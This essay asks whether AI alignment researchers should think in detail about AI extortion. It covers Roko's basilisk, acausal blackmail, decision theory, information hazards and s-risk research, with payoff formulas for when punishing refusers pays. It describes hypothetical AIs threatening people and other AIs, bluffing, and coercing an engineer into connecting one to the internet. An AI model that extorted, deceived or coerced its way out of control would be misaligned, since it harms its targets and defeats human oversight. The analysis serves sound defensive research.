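# Is it safe for AI alignment researchers to think in detail about AI extortion?

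## What AI extortion scenarios are, and what could be unsafe about them

In AI extortion, an AI system uses threats to get concessions from a person, a government or another AI. AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and a small part of it studies how powerful future systems might come to make such threats and how to make the threats fail. The threatened harms can be extreme. Since 2010, people in and around the field have disagreed about whether anyone should think the scenarios through in detail, and whether those who do should keep the subject apart from the rest of their thinking.

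### How extortion works

Extortion means threatening to harm someone, at some cost to the threatener, unless they comply with a demand. The researcher Tobias Baumann gives a bare example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and every dollar matters equally to them. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him and threatens to press it if he refuses. Subtraction gives what each of them holds at the end:

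| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Bob pays, the threat has cost Alice nothing, because she never touches the button. She faces a bill only when he refuses, and then only if she goes ahead. Follow-through, which means actually carrying out a threat after the target has refused, leaves her $500 poorer than walking away would. So a threat costs its maker something only if it fails. (Baumann sets aside the effort of preparing a threat and the damage that making one may do to a reputation.)

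This gives Bob a reason to doubt her. Once he has refused, pressing the button gains Alice nothing, and he can ignore her if he is sure she will see it that way. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, modelled a threatener who cannot bind herself in advance and found that she can extract no money with a threat that is costly to carry out. An extorter therefore needs a way to make the threat believable, such as a reputation for ruthlessness or a mechanism that carries it out automatically.

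The threat need not be very believable. If Bob considers only this encounter, paying $1,000 is better than refusing once the chance that Alice will carry out the threat passes one in ten, because that would cost him $10,000. If Alice has truly committed to carrying it out, she gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he refuses, so she comes out ahead on average if he is more than one-third likely to pay. But paying also shows future extorters that Bob is willing to pay.

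Extortion resembles trade in that two parties agree on a price and both end up better off than if talks had broken down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes the two using the "default option", roughly what each party would do if simply pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while in extortion one party threatens to make the other worse off than the default. Alice has no reason of her own to press the button, so by default Bob keeps his $10,000. Her demand forces him to choose between two losses. If she had offered to sell him a car for $1,000 instead, he could have declined and been no worse off.

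The default is not always easy to identify. Baumann's hard case is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past by default, so for them the law is technically extortion, yet most people have good reason to want it.

### Threats and astronomical suffering

Thinking in detail about AI extortion causes worry because the stakes are so high. The disputed research concerns s-risks (suffering risks), which involve suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines that scale as significant relative to all the suffering one should expect in the future. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) defines it as several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists now, which excludes even factory farming.

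Extortion is one of what Baumann calls agential s-risks, where someone causes vast suffering on purpose. Most proposed s-risks don't involve threats; the suffering could be a by-product of some other goal, or could occur in nature without any agent causing it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, if one side in a conflict is compassionate and the other is not, the indifferent side can threaten to bring about what the compassionate side most wants to avoid. Neither side has to enjoy cruelty. The Center's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes how AIs with different goals that fail to reach a compromise may create suffering as a tactic, even though all of them would have preferred to avoid that outcome.

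The arithmetic from Alice's example applies here too. When a threat succeeds, the extorter gains resources, which is bad, but the threatened suffering happens when a threat fails and the extorter carries it out. Preventing that suffering means making threats unattractive in the first place, which is why some researchers want to understand them.

Any estimate of how likely these scenarios are is a guess. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but says this is hard to know because the subject is neglected. In 2022 it estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on reducing s-risks, and only some of them study extortion. Because the group is so small, there is little direct evidence about how the work affects people, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other occupations.

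### Threats with and without contact

Ordinary extortion requires the extorter to communicate a demand to the target, who then decides whether to comply. An AI threatening a government or another AI would still be ordinary extortion in this sense, even if the threat were unusual.

Acausal extortion is supposedly extortion without contact, in which the target knows of the threat only by predicting what the extorter would do, and responds to it. The idea grew out of acausal trade. *Acausal Trade*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate.

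The entry *Roko's basilisk* on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, explains how a threat might replace the favour. Suppose that an earlier agent can read the program of a later agent that does not exist yet. The program does things the earlier agent likes if the earlier agent has left it a large sum of money, and things the earlier agent dislikes if not. If the earlier agent is certain that the later agent will exist, it seems to have a reason to pay, even though it has received no message. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, the 2010 argument that a future AI might punish people who foresaw it and did not help to create it.

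The example assumes exact knowledge of the program. Someone who only imagines that a future AI might want something, and might punish a refusal, doesn't have that knowledge. The argument depends partly on how far a person could ever get from vague imagining towards real prediction.

### What could be unsafe

"Unsafe" covers four different worries here, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

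Thinking about extortion might make the thinker a target. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) points out that an extorter who holds embarrassing information gains power over the victim only when the victim learns of the threat. If acausal extortion were possible, a person could learn of the threat through their own reasoning, without receiving a message. This worry applies almost entirely to acausal extortion, because an AI that states its demands openly can threaten people who have never thought about the subject.

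The work might also cause distress. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in 2016 that trying to avert future dystopias requires people to contemplate vast suffering regularly, which is often demotivating and "may result in depression", but it offered no data for this. Fear for oneself is another source of distress. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a 2023 post, the LessWrong user Raemon reports that about once a month the forum's moderators meet a new user, not necessarily a researcher, who is frightened of acausal extortion. Raemon suspects that many of these people are in an anxiety loop that no amount of explanation satisfies.

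Thinking in detail about extortion could also distort a researcher's judgement. Baumann warns that going into detail on any one scenario risks availability bias, the tendency to treat an example that comes easily to mind as more representative than it is. A researcher who has spent a year on one kind of threat may come to think it is the most likely kind. Avoiding the subject can distort judgement too, since the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that people avoid thinking about horrific possibilities and so underestimate how much suffering there may be in the future.

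Finally, the thinking might lead researchers to publish something harmful. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing an adversary's attention to an especially potent option. The risk exists even when the option is already public knowledge, because an adversary has countless options and needs help choosing. An analysis of which threats would work best, and against whom, could help extorters as well as defenders, and it might harm people who never read it.

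Resolving one of these worries does not resolve the others. A proof that acausal extortion cannot work on human beings would remove the danger of becoming a target, but it would not help a researcher who is distressed by thinking about suffering every day. People can also lose sleep over an argument that is false. The risk of publishing something that should have been kept private is likewise separate from the risk of becoming miserable or losing all sense of proportion, since either can happen without the other.

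People in these debates commonly use the term "information hazard" more broadly than Bostrom, who defines it as a risk of harm that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* clarifies that because the term refers to a risk, a paper can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows. It adds that the harm often falls on people other than the one who knows the information, though some writers wrongly reserve the term for knowledge that harms the person who has it. Bostrom's definition also requires the information to be true. If Roko's argument is unsound, the distress it causes is real but comes from believing something false, and Bostrom's paper leaves harms of that sort aside.

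### Two kinds of detail

Advice not to think about extortion "in detail" is ambiguous about which details to avoid. They could be structural (who threatens whom, and with what payoffs, commitments and knowledge) or experiential (what the threatened suffering would be like for its victims). These terms are specific to this report.

One of Baumann's scenarios shows the difference between structural and experiential detail. An AI demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill the engineer if it later takes over the world by some other route. Baumann asks whether the AI can predict the engineer better than the engineer can predict the AI, whether it could credibly commit to a killing that would serve no purpose after its victory, and whether the engineer can switch it off. These questions are all structural. Baumann also considers how badly the engineer wants to survive,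 but only as a quantity to weigh against others. The analysis doesn't need experiential detail, such as an account of the engineer's last hours.

Structural and experiential detail plausibly carry different dangers. If thinking could make anyone a target, it would be through structural detail, since acausal extortion would require an accurate model of the extorter's decision. Distress at other people's suffering seems more likely to come from experiential detail. Bostrom calls part of this danger "evocation hazard", meaning that a vivid description can trigger psychological processes that the same facts in dry prose would not.

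### Walling the subject off

Compartmentalisation means keeping a belief or subject from influencing the rest of one's thoughts, feelings and actions. LessWrong's *Compartmentalization* gives the example of a religious scientist who does not apply scientific thinking outside the lab. The word is usually a criticism on that forum, and LessWrong's older entry describes the habit as not following a piece of knowledge to its logical conclusion. In the debate about AI extortion, compartmentalisation can also be a recommendation. A researcher might model threats during working hours and choose not to let the conclusions affect how they sleep, give money or plan their life.

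Institutional compartmentalisation is a different practice, in which organisations restrict who may know about or discuss a subject, internally or with one another. A research group does this when it circulates a memo on extortion to only five named colleagues, regardless of how those five manage their own thoughts about it. The restriction may limit harmful publication, but it doesn't protect the memo's readers from distress, and it may keep the memo from colleagues who would have spotted a mistake.

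### The main views

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, took the most restrictive position. In a 2010 comment reproduced on the Alignment Forum, he said people should not think about distant extorters in enough detail to give them a motive to act. Raemon holds that acausal extortion "really just doesn't work on humans", and that frightened people are better off turning to something else than continuing to analyse it. A commenter on the same post agrees about humans but worries that this reassurance would no longer apply once advanced AI exists.

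Baumann and the Center on Long-Term Risk think that preventing such outcomes requires studying how they could come about. A more cautious position would allow this research only if researchers keep it separate from the rest of their lives. Critics of compartmentalisation reply that beliefs kept separate in this way also go uncorrected.

The post *ASI Already Knows About Torture* defends open discussion, arguing that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would think of threats without human help. One reply recommends roughly the present level of caution, and asks anyone who doubts that a subject is hazardous to talk privately with the people who are worried before arguing the point in public.

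## The case for not thinking about extortion in detail

### Roko's post and Yudkowsky's reply

The argument for avoiding this subject dates from a quarrel on LessWrong in July 2010. A user called Roko was considering coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection. Such an AI would have reason to hasten its own creation, because it could start saving lives as soon as it existed. One commenter in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a 2014 LessWrong thread about a webcomic, estimates the number at about 150,000 lives a day. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore adopt a policy of punishing people who had known about the risk of human extinction and had not given all their spare income to reducing it. The most likely targets would be people who had thought about the argument, because they were the most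 likely to predict what the AI would do.

Roko presented this as a reason never to build an AI of that kind. Many later accounts mistake it for an appeal for donations, as Bensinger (2015) discusses in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. In the original discussion, another user objected that threats of torture would bring a furious mob to the developers' gates and no extra money. Roko agreed: "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted a different design that could not threaten people who were trying to reduce the risk. Bensinger thinks later writers confused a conditional statement with an argument. Someone who believes a certain AI would punish people for not helping may decide to help, but may just as well decide to oppose building it.

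Yudkowsky replied angrily, partly in capitals, that people must not think in "sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking gives the superintelligences a motive to follow through. He then deleted the post, saying that it could give people horrible nightmares (Roko had mentioned one such case) and could give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out blackmail against anyone foolish enough to think about them in that much detail. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew the necessary detail, and he was not sure that he knew it himself.

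As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed in the same comment that agents accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought this arrangement would obviously be stable but could not prove it, and he wanted people to stay away from the subject until someone did. In his view, any acausal trade worth making could wait for a friendly AI to handle it.

In 2014 he gave a different explanation on Reddit. He said he had never believed Roko's version, because an AI built around humanity's considered wishes obviously would not torture people. But he thought the idea resembled a large class of possible hazards, and that some unknown variant might survive the objections. Since no one could benefit from learning about any of the variants, he thought it hardly mattered how likely they were. He said he had deleted the post because "there was no upside" to reading it.

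Readers disagree about how well this fits what he wrote in 2010. One commenter on Bensinger's post takes the original outburst as evidence of real fear. Bensinger wrote in the same discussion that he would be greatly surprised if Yudkowsky saw even a 5% chance that a quick repair could make the argument work on humans, and that anger probably explained more of the ban. Another commenter agreed that a quick repair was unlikely but guessed that Yudkowsky saw about a 10% chance that some version was viable. The two guesses are compatible, because a version could work on some agents without working on people.

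In 2010 Yudkowsky argued that a person's own thinking could give an AI an incentive to harm them. In 2014 he made a different argument, that there is nothing to gain from such thinking, which would justify caution even if the 2010 claim is probably false.

### How thinking could give an AI a motive

The claim about incentives rests on a puzzle about prediction. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so it is the rational choice under causal decision theory, in which only the effects of a choice matter.

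Suppose the players are exact copies. They will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating seems wiser, even though neither player's choice causes the other's. Yudkowsky devised timeless decision theory to recommend cooperation in such cases. The cryptographer Wei Dai followed with updateless decision theory, whose most popular version selects the best policy instead of the best single action.

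Roko applied this reasoning to threats. Suppose someone can predict a future AI well enough to base their decision on what it will actually do. The AI then has a reason to be the kind that punishes people who refuse, even though they have already made their decision. If the person cannot predict the AI, they will decide the same way whatever it does, so punishing them achieves nothing. This is why Yudkowsky warned specifically against thinking about such threats in detail.

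Four quantities are enough to work out when a policy of punishing refusers pays:

- *g* is what the extorter gains if the target complies.
- *c* is what follow-through costs the extorter.
- *q* is the chance that the target's choice tracks the extorter's real policy, meaning that the target decides in the light of what the extorter would actually do.
- *r* is the chance that a target of that kind complies.

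The policy wins compliance with probability *qr*, and each success is worth *g*. In all other cases the target refuses and the extorter pays *c*. Compared with never punishing anyone, the policy is worth on average

*qrg* − (1 − *qr*)*c*

This is positive only if *q* is greater than *c* ÷ [*r*(*g* + *c*)].

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody knows the real values. If *g* is 1,000, *c* is 10 and *r* is 0.2, punishing refusers benefits the extorter only when *q* exceeds about 0.05. At a *q* of 0.1, the extorter gains 20 on average from compliance and loses 9.8 on punishment. At a *q* of 0.01, it gains 2 and loses almost 10. If *r* is instead zero, so that even a perfectly informed target always refuses, the extorter loses 10 every time.

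Changing the cost or the compliance rate moves the threshold a long way:

| Cost of follow-through (*c*) | Chance that a tracking target complies (*r*) | Punishment pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.005 | no value is high enough |

A superintelligence with vast resources might need almost none of them to punish one person. If *c* were 0.01, a one-in-20,000 chance that the target's choice tracked its policy would be enough. So the threat could still work even if people are unlikely to predict such an AI correctly. It would fail only if *q* or *r* were almost zero.

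As a simplification, the formula counts everyone whose choice does not track the policy as a refuser, though some of this group would give in to an AI they had only imagined. The policy does not cause their compliance, because they would have complied even if the extorter never punished anyone, but it leaves the extorter fewer people to punish. If this group gave in at the same 20% rate, the threshold in the main example would fall from about 0.05 to 0.04.

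An extorter might also be able to tell afterwards whose choices had tracked its policy. It would then do better to punish only those of them who refused. In the example, this policy would gain the extorter an average of 192 for each person whose choice tracked it (an average gain of 200 minus an average loss of 8), so it would be worthwhile however rare such people were. The extorter would leave everyone else alone, since punishing them could not have affected what they did. An individual's danger therefore depends on whether their own choice tracks the policy.

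### Why vivid imagining does not help the extorter

When someone pictures an AI that punishes people who refuse its demands, the punishment comes from their own imagination. They would have pictured the same thing and made the same decision even if the real AI never punished anyone. Imagining the suffering more vividly or inventing a more elaborate motive for the AI gives them no information about what any actual AI would do.

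Real information about the AI's decision procedure could raise *q*. In the example of the agent who pays a later agent in advance, the first agent has read the second one's program. One LessWrong commenter, replying to a frightened newcomer, says that a person today would need mathematics about a specific AI architecture, good enough to show that the AI could recognize that the person could predict whether it would follow through. The commenter adds that anyone who has done only loose philosophy is far from having this, and that a superintelligence would know it. The same commenter recalls the AI researcher Nate Soares answering "Flatly: yes" when someone asked whether the chance of punishment being worthwhile could really be as low as 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>.

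The newcomer doubted that the prediction had to be so accurate, and the low thresholds above make that doubt worth answering. Bensinger writes that agents can have reason to cooperate when their decision-making is only 90% similar. He adds that if enough is at stake, it can be rational to cooperate even if this only lowers the other agent's chance of defecting from 100% to 99%. The newcomer thought that humans might have this much in common with a superintelligence, and might at least grasp the core of its reasoning, for example that it would probably want to exist.

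That may be a good guess about AIs in general, but it does not help with the one fact that matters, which is whether the AI would follow through. An AI that punishes, an AI that bluffs and an AI that never thinks about people from the past could all want to exist. Someone who knows only this cannot tell which one is real, and so cannot base a decision on it. General similarity raises *q* only if it extends to the decision about follow-through. This is a strong reason to think that *q* is tiny for anyone alive today, although it does not give a number, and Soares's answer was not a calculation.

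Another LessWrong user tried to get around the difficulty by imagining a less intelligent extorter, an alien who controls an obedient superintelligence and uses it to watch people on Earth. The user reasoned that humans can't predict a superintelligence but might be able to predict an alien. Someone replied that we know nothing about aliens either and can imagine countless kinds. Without some evidence about the alien, its lower intelligence doesn't make it easier to predict.

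### Why carry out the threat at all?

The most common objection on LessWrong in 2010 was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did before. Alice was in much the same position once Bob had refused to pay. The objection is decisive under causal decision theory, because nothing the AI does now can cause more people to have helped it in the past.

Yudkowsky considers this incomplete. Anyone who thinks exact copies should cooperate already accepts that an agent can have reason to act for the sake of something its action does not cause, and the same reasoning might support a threat. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a user called Jiro similarly argues that an AI that commits to punishing people who refuse does slightly worse whenever they refuse, but may still do better on average because some people will foresee the commitment and submit. Jiro adds that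 the AI can commit after its target chooses, as long as it does so before learning the choice.

Others in the thread replied that an AI cannot commit to anything until it exists, and that if people refuse to submit, nobody will build the punishing kind. Jiro answered that refusal might stop an AI from becoming a punisher, but could hardly stop it from existing. The exchange was inconclusive because the answer depends on which decision theory a future AI would use, and nobody knows that. Even an AI that began with causal decision theory might rewrite itself to honour commitments, because other agents would then trust it more. But as one LessWrong commenter observes, it would benefit from the change only in its future, so it would have no reason to apply the new policy to people who had already made their choices.

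An extorter would also do better by bluffing. Ideally, it would get people to believe the threat and comply without using any resources to punish those who refused. Yudkowsky compared this in 2014 to defecting against a player who cooperates. To rule out a bluff, the target would need to know a great deal about the extorter, and he wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" knew enough to become a target even on purpose. He said he was holding back further obstacles in case this one had a flaw, so readers cannot check those.

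A commenter on Bensinger's post thought the bluffing objection contradicted itself, because if a superintelligence can fool people into expecting punishment, they can't also know that its threats are empty. Bensinger answered that an AI can fool people only once it exists. A person today is dealing with their own crude mental model of an AI, which has no special powers of deception.

One reader of Raemon's post asked why real punishment might not raise the chance of cooperation slightly, and so be worth a small amount of resources. It would be if people's cooperation depended on whether the punishment was real, but it achieves nothing if they cannot tell a punisher from a bluffer. The bluffing objection therefore succeeds because *q* is tiny, and it offers little extra reassurance to anyone who doubts that.

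### Refusing on principle

People who are unsure about *q* can still influence *r*. If they would refuse even a threat they knew was real, punishing them would only waste the extorter's resources. This defence works whether or not anyone can predict a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky recommended it in 2010 when he said to ignore all acausal blackmail. Updateless decision theory gives a rationale for it. Giving in may look better once a threat has arrived, but an agent with a policy of giving in will receive more threats.

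Refusal need not be absolute. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a game in which two players divide $10 and get nothing if they cannot agree. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below five in six. The other player then expects slightly less than the $5 Yudkowsky considers fair, and so gains nothing by demanding more. The two still reach a deal most of the time.

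The same method gives a much lower figure for extortion, because an extorter who makes no threat is entitled to nothing. With *g* at 1,000 and *c* at 10, a threat against a perfectly informed target stops benefiting the extorter when the chance of compliance falls below 10 ÷ 1,010, or just under 1%. Giving in once in 50 times would therefore make a person worth threatening, but giving in once in 200 times would not.

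One of Bensinger's critics says that people cannot reliably commit in advance to resist blackmail. Bensinger accepts that humans follow no decision theory consistently, and that they give in to some blackmailers and resist others. But he thinks that rational agents have an incentive to punish attempts at blackmail. If so, a threat could make an AI less likely to exist. Roko himself concluded from the threat that nobody should build the AI. An extorter would have to weigh the people it scared into helping against the people it turned into opponents.

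A more troubling reply is that extorters can adopt policies too. In a LessWrong discussion of bargaining, a commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the problem as symmetrical. The target wants to refuse whatever the extorter does, so that threats are pointless, and the extorter wants to punish refusal whatever the target does, so that refusing is pointless. The commenter mentions some things that could favour targets, such as cooperation among them, but expects that other things could favour extorters.

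*The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that learn about one another gradually and make choices and commitments along the way. An agent that always picks the action with the best consequences will be "cravenly submissive" to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it acts. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who notices that the oncoming car has no steering wheel has to swerve. Learning early that an extorter has committed itself could therefore be a disadvantage, even for an agent that predicts perfectly well.

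*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that the deadlines are not very urgent and do not force rational agents into rash commitments. In thought experiments, the agents that win commitment races are too simple to negotiate with. The post argues that a real agent that simple would either be too stupid to have any power or have been created by something more intelligent, which others could bargain with instead.

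That reply assumes that people can tell when someone has created a threat to influence them. Another LessWrong commenter raises the case of a boulder rolling towards a car. Everyone swerves for a boulder, so an extorter has a reason to make itself look like one. The answer in that discussion was to swerve for natural boulders but never for those that somebody made to influence the driver, which works only if the driver can tell them apart.

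For a person deciding what to read or think about, the race supports only the modest precaution of resolving to refuse threats before studying anyone who might make them. It would justify permanently avoiding the subject only if people were bound to abandon that resolution as soon as they understood a threat.

Nobody has proved that any decision theory is immune to blackmail, or that timeless or updateless decision theory recommends giving in to it. If either did, that would be evidence that it was not the ideal theory. Theorists have also not yet formally defined what a world without successful blackmail would look like. These gaps matter little to a person who declines to obey an AI they have imagined, but they matter far more to anyone designing an AI that will have to respond to threats from other AIs.

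### Extorters who want different things

Anyone who decided to comply would still have to work out what the extorter wanted. One AI might punish people who did not help to create it, while a rival might punish those who did. A third might punish people for taking threats seriously. The objection resembles an old reply to Pascal's wager, that different gods might reward opposite beliefs. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, compares Roko's argument with the wager.

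A commenter on Bensinger's post imagines rival AIs bidding for human support. An AI that only threatens people would lose to one that also offers rewards, which would lose to one that asks for less, perhaps a single payment of one cent. The final winner would offer rewards and make no threats. Someone else pointed out that the AIs could promise anything and need not keep their word. That is true, but they would not have to carry out their threats either.

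The newcomer who worried about low accuracy had a better counter-argument, that the possibilities do not cancel out. An AI is more likely to want to exist than not to exist, so threats that favour its creation are more likely than threats that oppose it. Roko's version is also famous, so people and AIs might each expect the other to have that version in mind. And if a single AI came to dominate the future, it would have no rivals.

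Even so, it is hard to turn "an AI wants to exist" into an instruction. Roko's AI would have punished people for failing to fund work against extinction, but in the popular version of the same thought experiment, people must help to build the AI. Someone who thinks that AI development is the main threat to human survival could not obey both demands. Conflicting demands make every threat harder to obey, and so less worthwhile to carry out. The user who proposed the alien scenario found no comfort in conflicting demands, because somebody would then punish you whatever you did, but an extorter that cannot change what people do has no reason to spend resources punishing them.

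### Acausal normalcy

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks the picture of a lone extorter and a lone victim is misleading. In his view, no information about acausal trade is a powerful hazard to people who reason clearly about it. Stories about acausal trade usually describe two civilisations that reach a deal by running nested simulations of each other. Critch points out that short proofs about what the other side would agree to take much less computation than simulations. It is also more efficient to find out what many civilisations would accept than to bargain with them one at a time.

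He expects the result to look like a society with shared norms, a condition he calls "acausal normalcy". The likeliest norms are those that respect boundaries. For example, you should have someone's consent before you enter their home, and an alien civilisation should have ours before it interferes with the Earth. On this view, humanity has long been working towards such norms through moral philosophy, and dwelling on the worst possible trading partner is the wrong place to start.

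His point about proofs could weaken Raemon's reassurance, which rests partly on the computing power needed to model a superintelligence. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain for that, but if a short proof can do the job of a simulation, the computing requirement protects people less than it seemed to. People are still protected by a lack of information, because a proof about a particular agent needs true premises about that agent, and nobody has any about an AI that does not yet exist.

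Norms also do not bind everyone. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them. One reply to his post suggests that much of this supposed society may consist of misaligned AIs that other civilisations built by accident. Another suggests that humanity may already have marked itself as a rule-breaker by the way it treats animals. The theory gives some reason to doubt that extortion is the usual relationship between powerful minds, but it is a much weaker guide to how any one of them would behave.

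### When AI systems do the predicting

Most of these objections concern people thinking without help. Wei Dai agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it is aligned.

The formula suggests one way things could go wrong. An advanced AI might predict another AI far better than any person could, so *q* would no longer be close to zero. If people had handed important decisions to such a system, an extorter would only need the system, not any human, to take its threats seriously. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on *r*, the system's readiness to give in, which its designers would have had to get right beforehand.

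Wei Dai thinks that fully understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably will not solve soon without a superintelligence's help. He therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they correct their users' mistakes instead of deferring to them. In his comment on Raemon's post, he adds that he would point people towards the subject only if he thought they could help solve it.

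This changes the advice about avoiding the subject. People alive today are safe from acausal extortion largely because they know so little about future AIs, and staying ignorant takes no effort. AI systems that act for them may know much more. Relying on those systems' ignorance would be risky, so someone has to work out how the systems should respond to threats.

### Does the either-or argument apply to researchers?

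Raemon advises readers who cannot settle these questions not to think about acausal trade. If it is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it is not, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time.

This works well for a frightened reader, who can stop without first resolving a dispute in decision theory and loses nothing of value by stopping. Raemon wrote the post for such people. In the comments he accepts that there are legitimate ways to advance the understanding of acausal trade, but doubts that someone who is currently distressed about it could contribute soon. He also says he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. His acquaintances aren't a representative sample, but they do show that people can take an interest in the subject without being afraid of it.

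Both halves of the argument are incomplete when applied to researchers. The first half covers the danger of thinking about extortion but not the possible benefits. A researcher could reasonably accept a very small personal risk to make AI systems harder to extort. The first half also leaves out ordinary extortion, which does not depend on what the target has been thinking about. The second half implies that a subject is useless to study if it cannot hurt the thinker, but Wei Dai worries that humans might be safe while the AI systems that act for them are not.

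Another commenter on Raemon's post proposes a more practical test, asking whether the researcher has a workable approach. The commenter reasons that many questions would be enormously important if anyone could do something about them, but are unimportant in practice because nobody knows how to work on them. A frightened newcomer almost certainly has no workable approach to extortion.

Yudkowsky's 2014 argument has the same weakness as Raemon's, because it too works only if there is nothing to gain. Roko was trying to expose a fault in a proposed AI design, and several commenters on Bensinger's post argue that a forum devoted to AI safety was the right place to do it. Bensinger replies that Roko did not need the basilisk to make this point, and could have said in one sentence that a utilitarian AI will commit atrocities for the greater good, so the proposed design is dangerous because it is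 utilitarian.

If Bensinger is right, the frightening scenario added possible harm to Roko's argument without strengthening it. A researcher who can make a point without constructing a threat has good reason to leave the threat out. Someone working out how an AI should respond to credible threats must specify payoffs and commitments, but can do so for extorters in general. The only kind of detail that would raise *q* is an accurate prediction of a particular future AI, which this work doesn't require.

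## The case for working through the scenarios

Researchers study AI extortion mostly to prevent it, and they think prevention depends on knowing how threats work. The Center on Long-Term Risk does much of the technical research. The Center for Reducing Suffering, another small organisation concerned with s-risks, has begun teaching the subject to newcomers.

### From possible threats to prevention

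The case starts from the claim that powerful AIs might threaten one another and sometimes carry out the threats. High intelligence might not prevent this. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that early advanced AIs might bargain badly, because being good at other things does not automatically make them good at bargaining.

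DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center in April 2026, describes how two capable AIs could blunder into conflict. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both lock in the demand, and only then discover that together they have claimed 120%.

Such outcomes depend on conditions people could change, such as how much a threatener stands to lose and who can make binding commitments. To find out which conditions matter, researchers have to examine how threats succeed and fail. This work may also have a deadline. An AI with settled goals has reason to preserve them and pass them on to its successors, so a bad way of handling threats could become permanent.

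The most obvious objection is that these futures are too unlikely to deserve the effort. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. But it argued in 2016 that vast suffering could come about in many ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. For example, if there were ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 10%. Extortion is only one of the routes, so this argument strengthens the case for studying s-risks in general but gives no reason to think extortion itself is more likely.

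The case for studying extortion in particular therefore rests on how bad the outcome would be and how few people are working on the problem. Someone who thinks a surviving civilisation would probably be very good could accept all this and still prefer to work on preventing extinction.

The Center for Reducing Suffering invites such doubts in *Facing Up to the Worst*, which explains why it is offering a six-week online fellowship on s-risks, to begin in early February 2026. Participants may decide that s-risks are too improbable or too hard to influence, or that the subject resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of something enormous overrides every ordinary concern. But the organisation holds that people can reach such conclusions only after carefully considering how the worst outcomes might arise and what could stop them.

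Asking everyone to investigate AI extortion before setting it aside is too much, since nobody can do that for every speculative catastrophe. There is a better case for a few people investigating it, so that others can rely on what they find.

### What makes extortion pay

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann breaks a threat down into the conditions that make it work and looks for ways to change each one. He starts with the payoffs, using an example in which Alice threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. Carrying out the threat would cost her $500, so she stands to gain twice what she could lose, and the threat would hurt Bob 20 times as much as it hurts her. If Bob refuses, he saves $1,000 if she is bluffing but loses $9,000 more than he would have by paying if she is not. Extortion works well only when all three comparisons favour the extorter, so anything that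 makes carrying out threats worse for the extorter or less damaging to the target helps to prevent it.

A counterthreat can raise the cost of carrying out a threat. Suppose Bob has his own button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500, so a committed Alice comes out ahead only if Bob is more than 71% likely to pay, up from one-third without his button. Baumann suggests keeping all powerful agents vulnerable enough to retaliation that they are afraid to extort, much as criminal law does for people. But weapons meant to deter extortion look just like weapons meant for committing it, and retaliation can escalate a conflict.

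Reputation also affects the payoffs. A gang may win respect by carrying out a threat, but Baumann expects that making threats usually harms the extorter's reputation, because others become less willing to cooperate. A target who gives in invites more threats. This suggests announcing in advance that one will never give in, since breaking a public promise would damage the target's reputation, which makes the promise more believable. Such promises are hard to keep. According to Baumann, all the major Western powers signed a commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and Britain stick to it.

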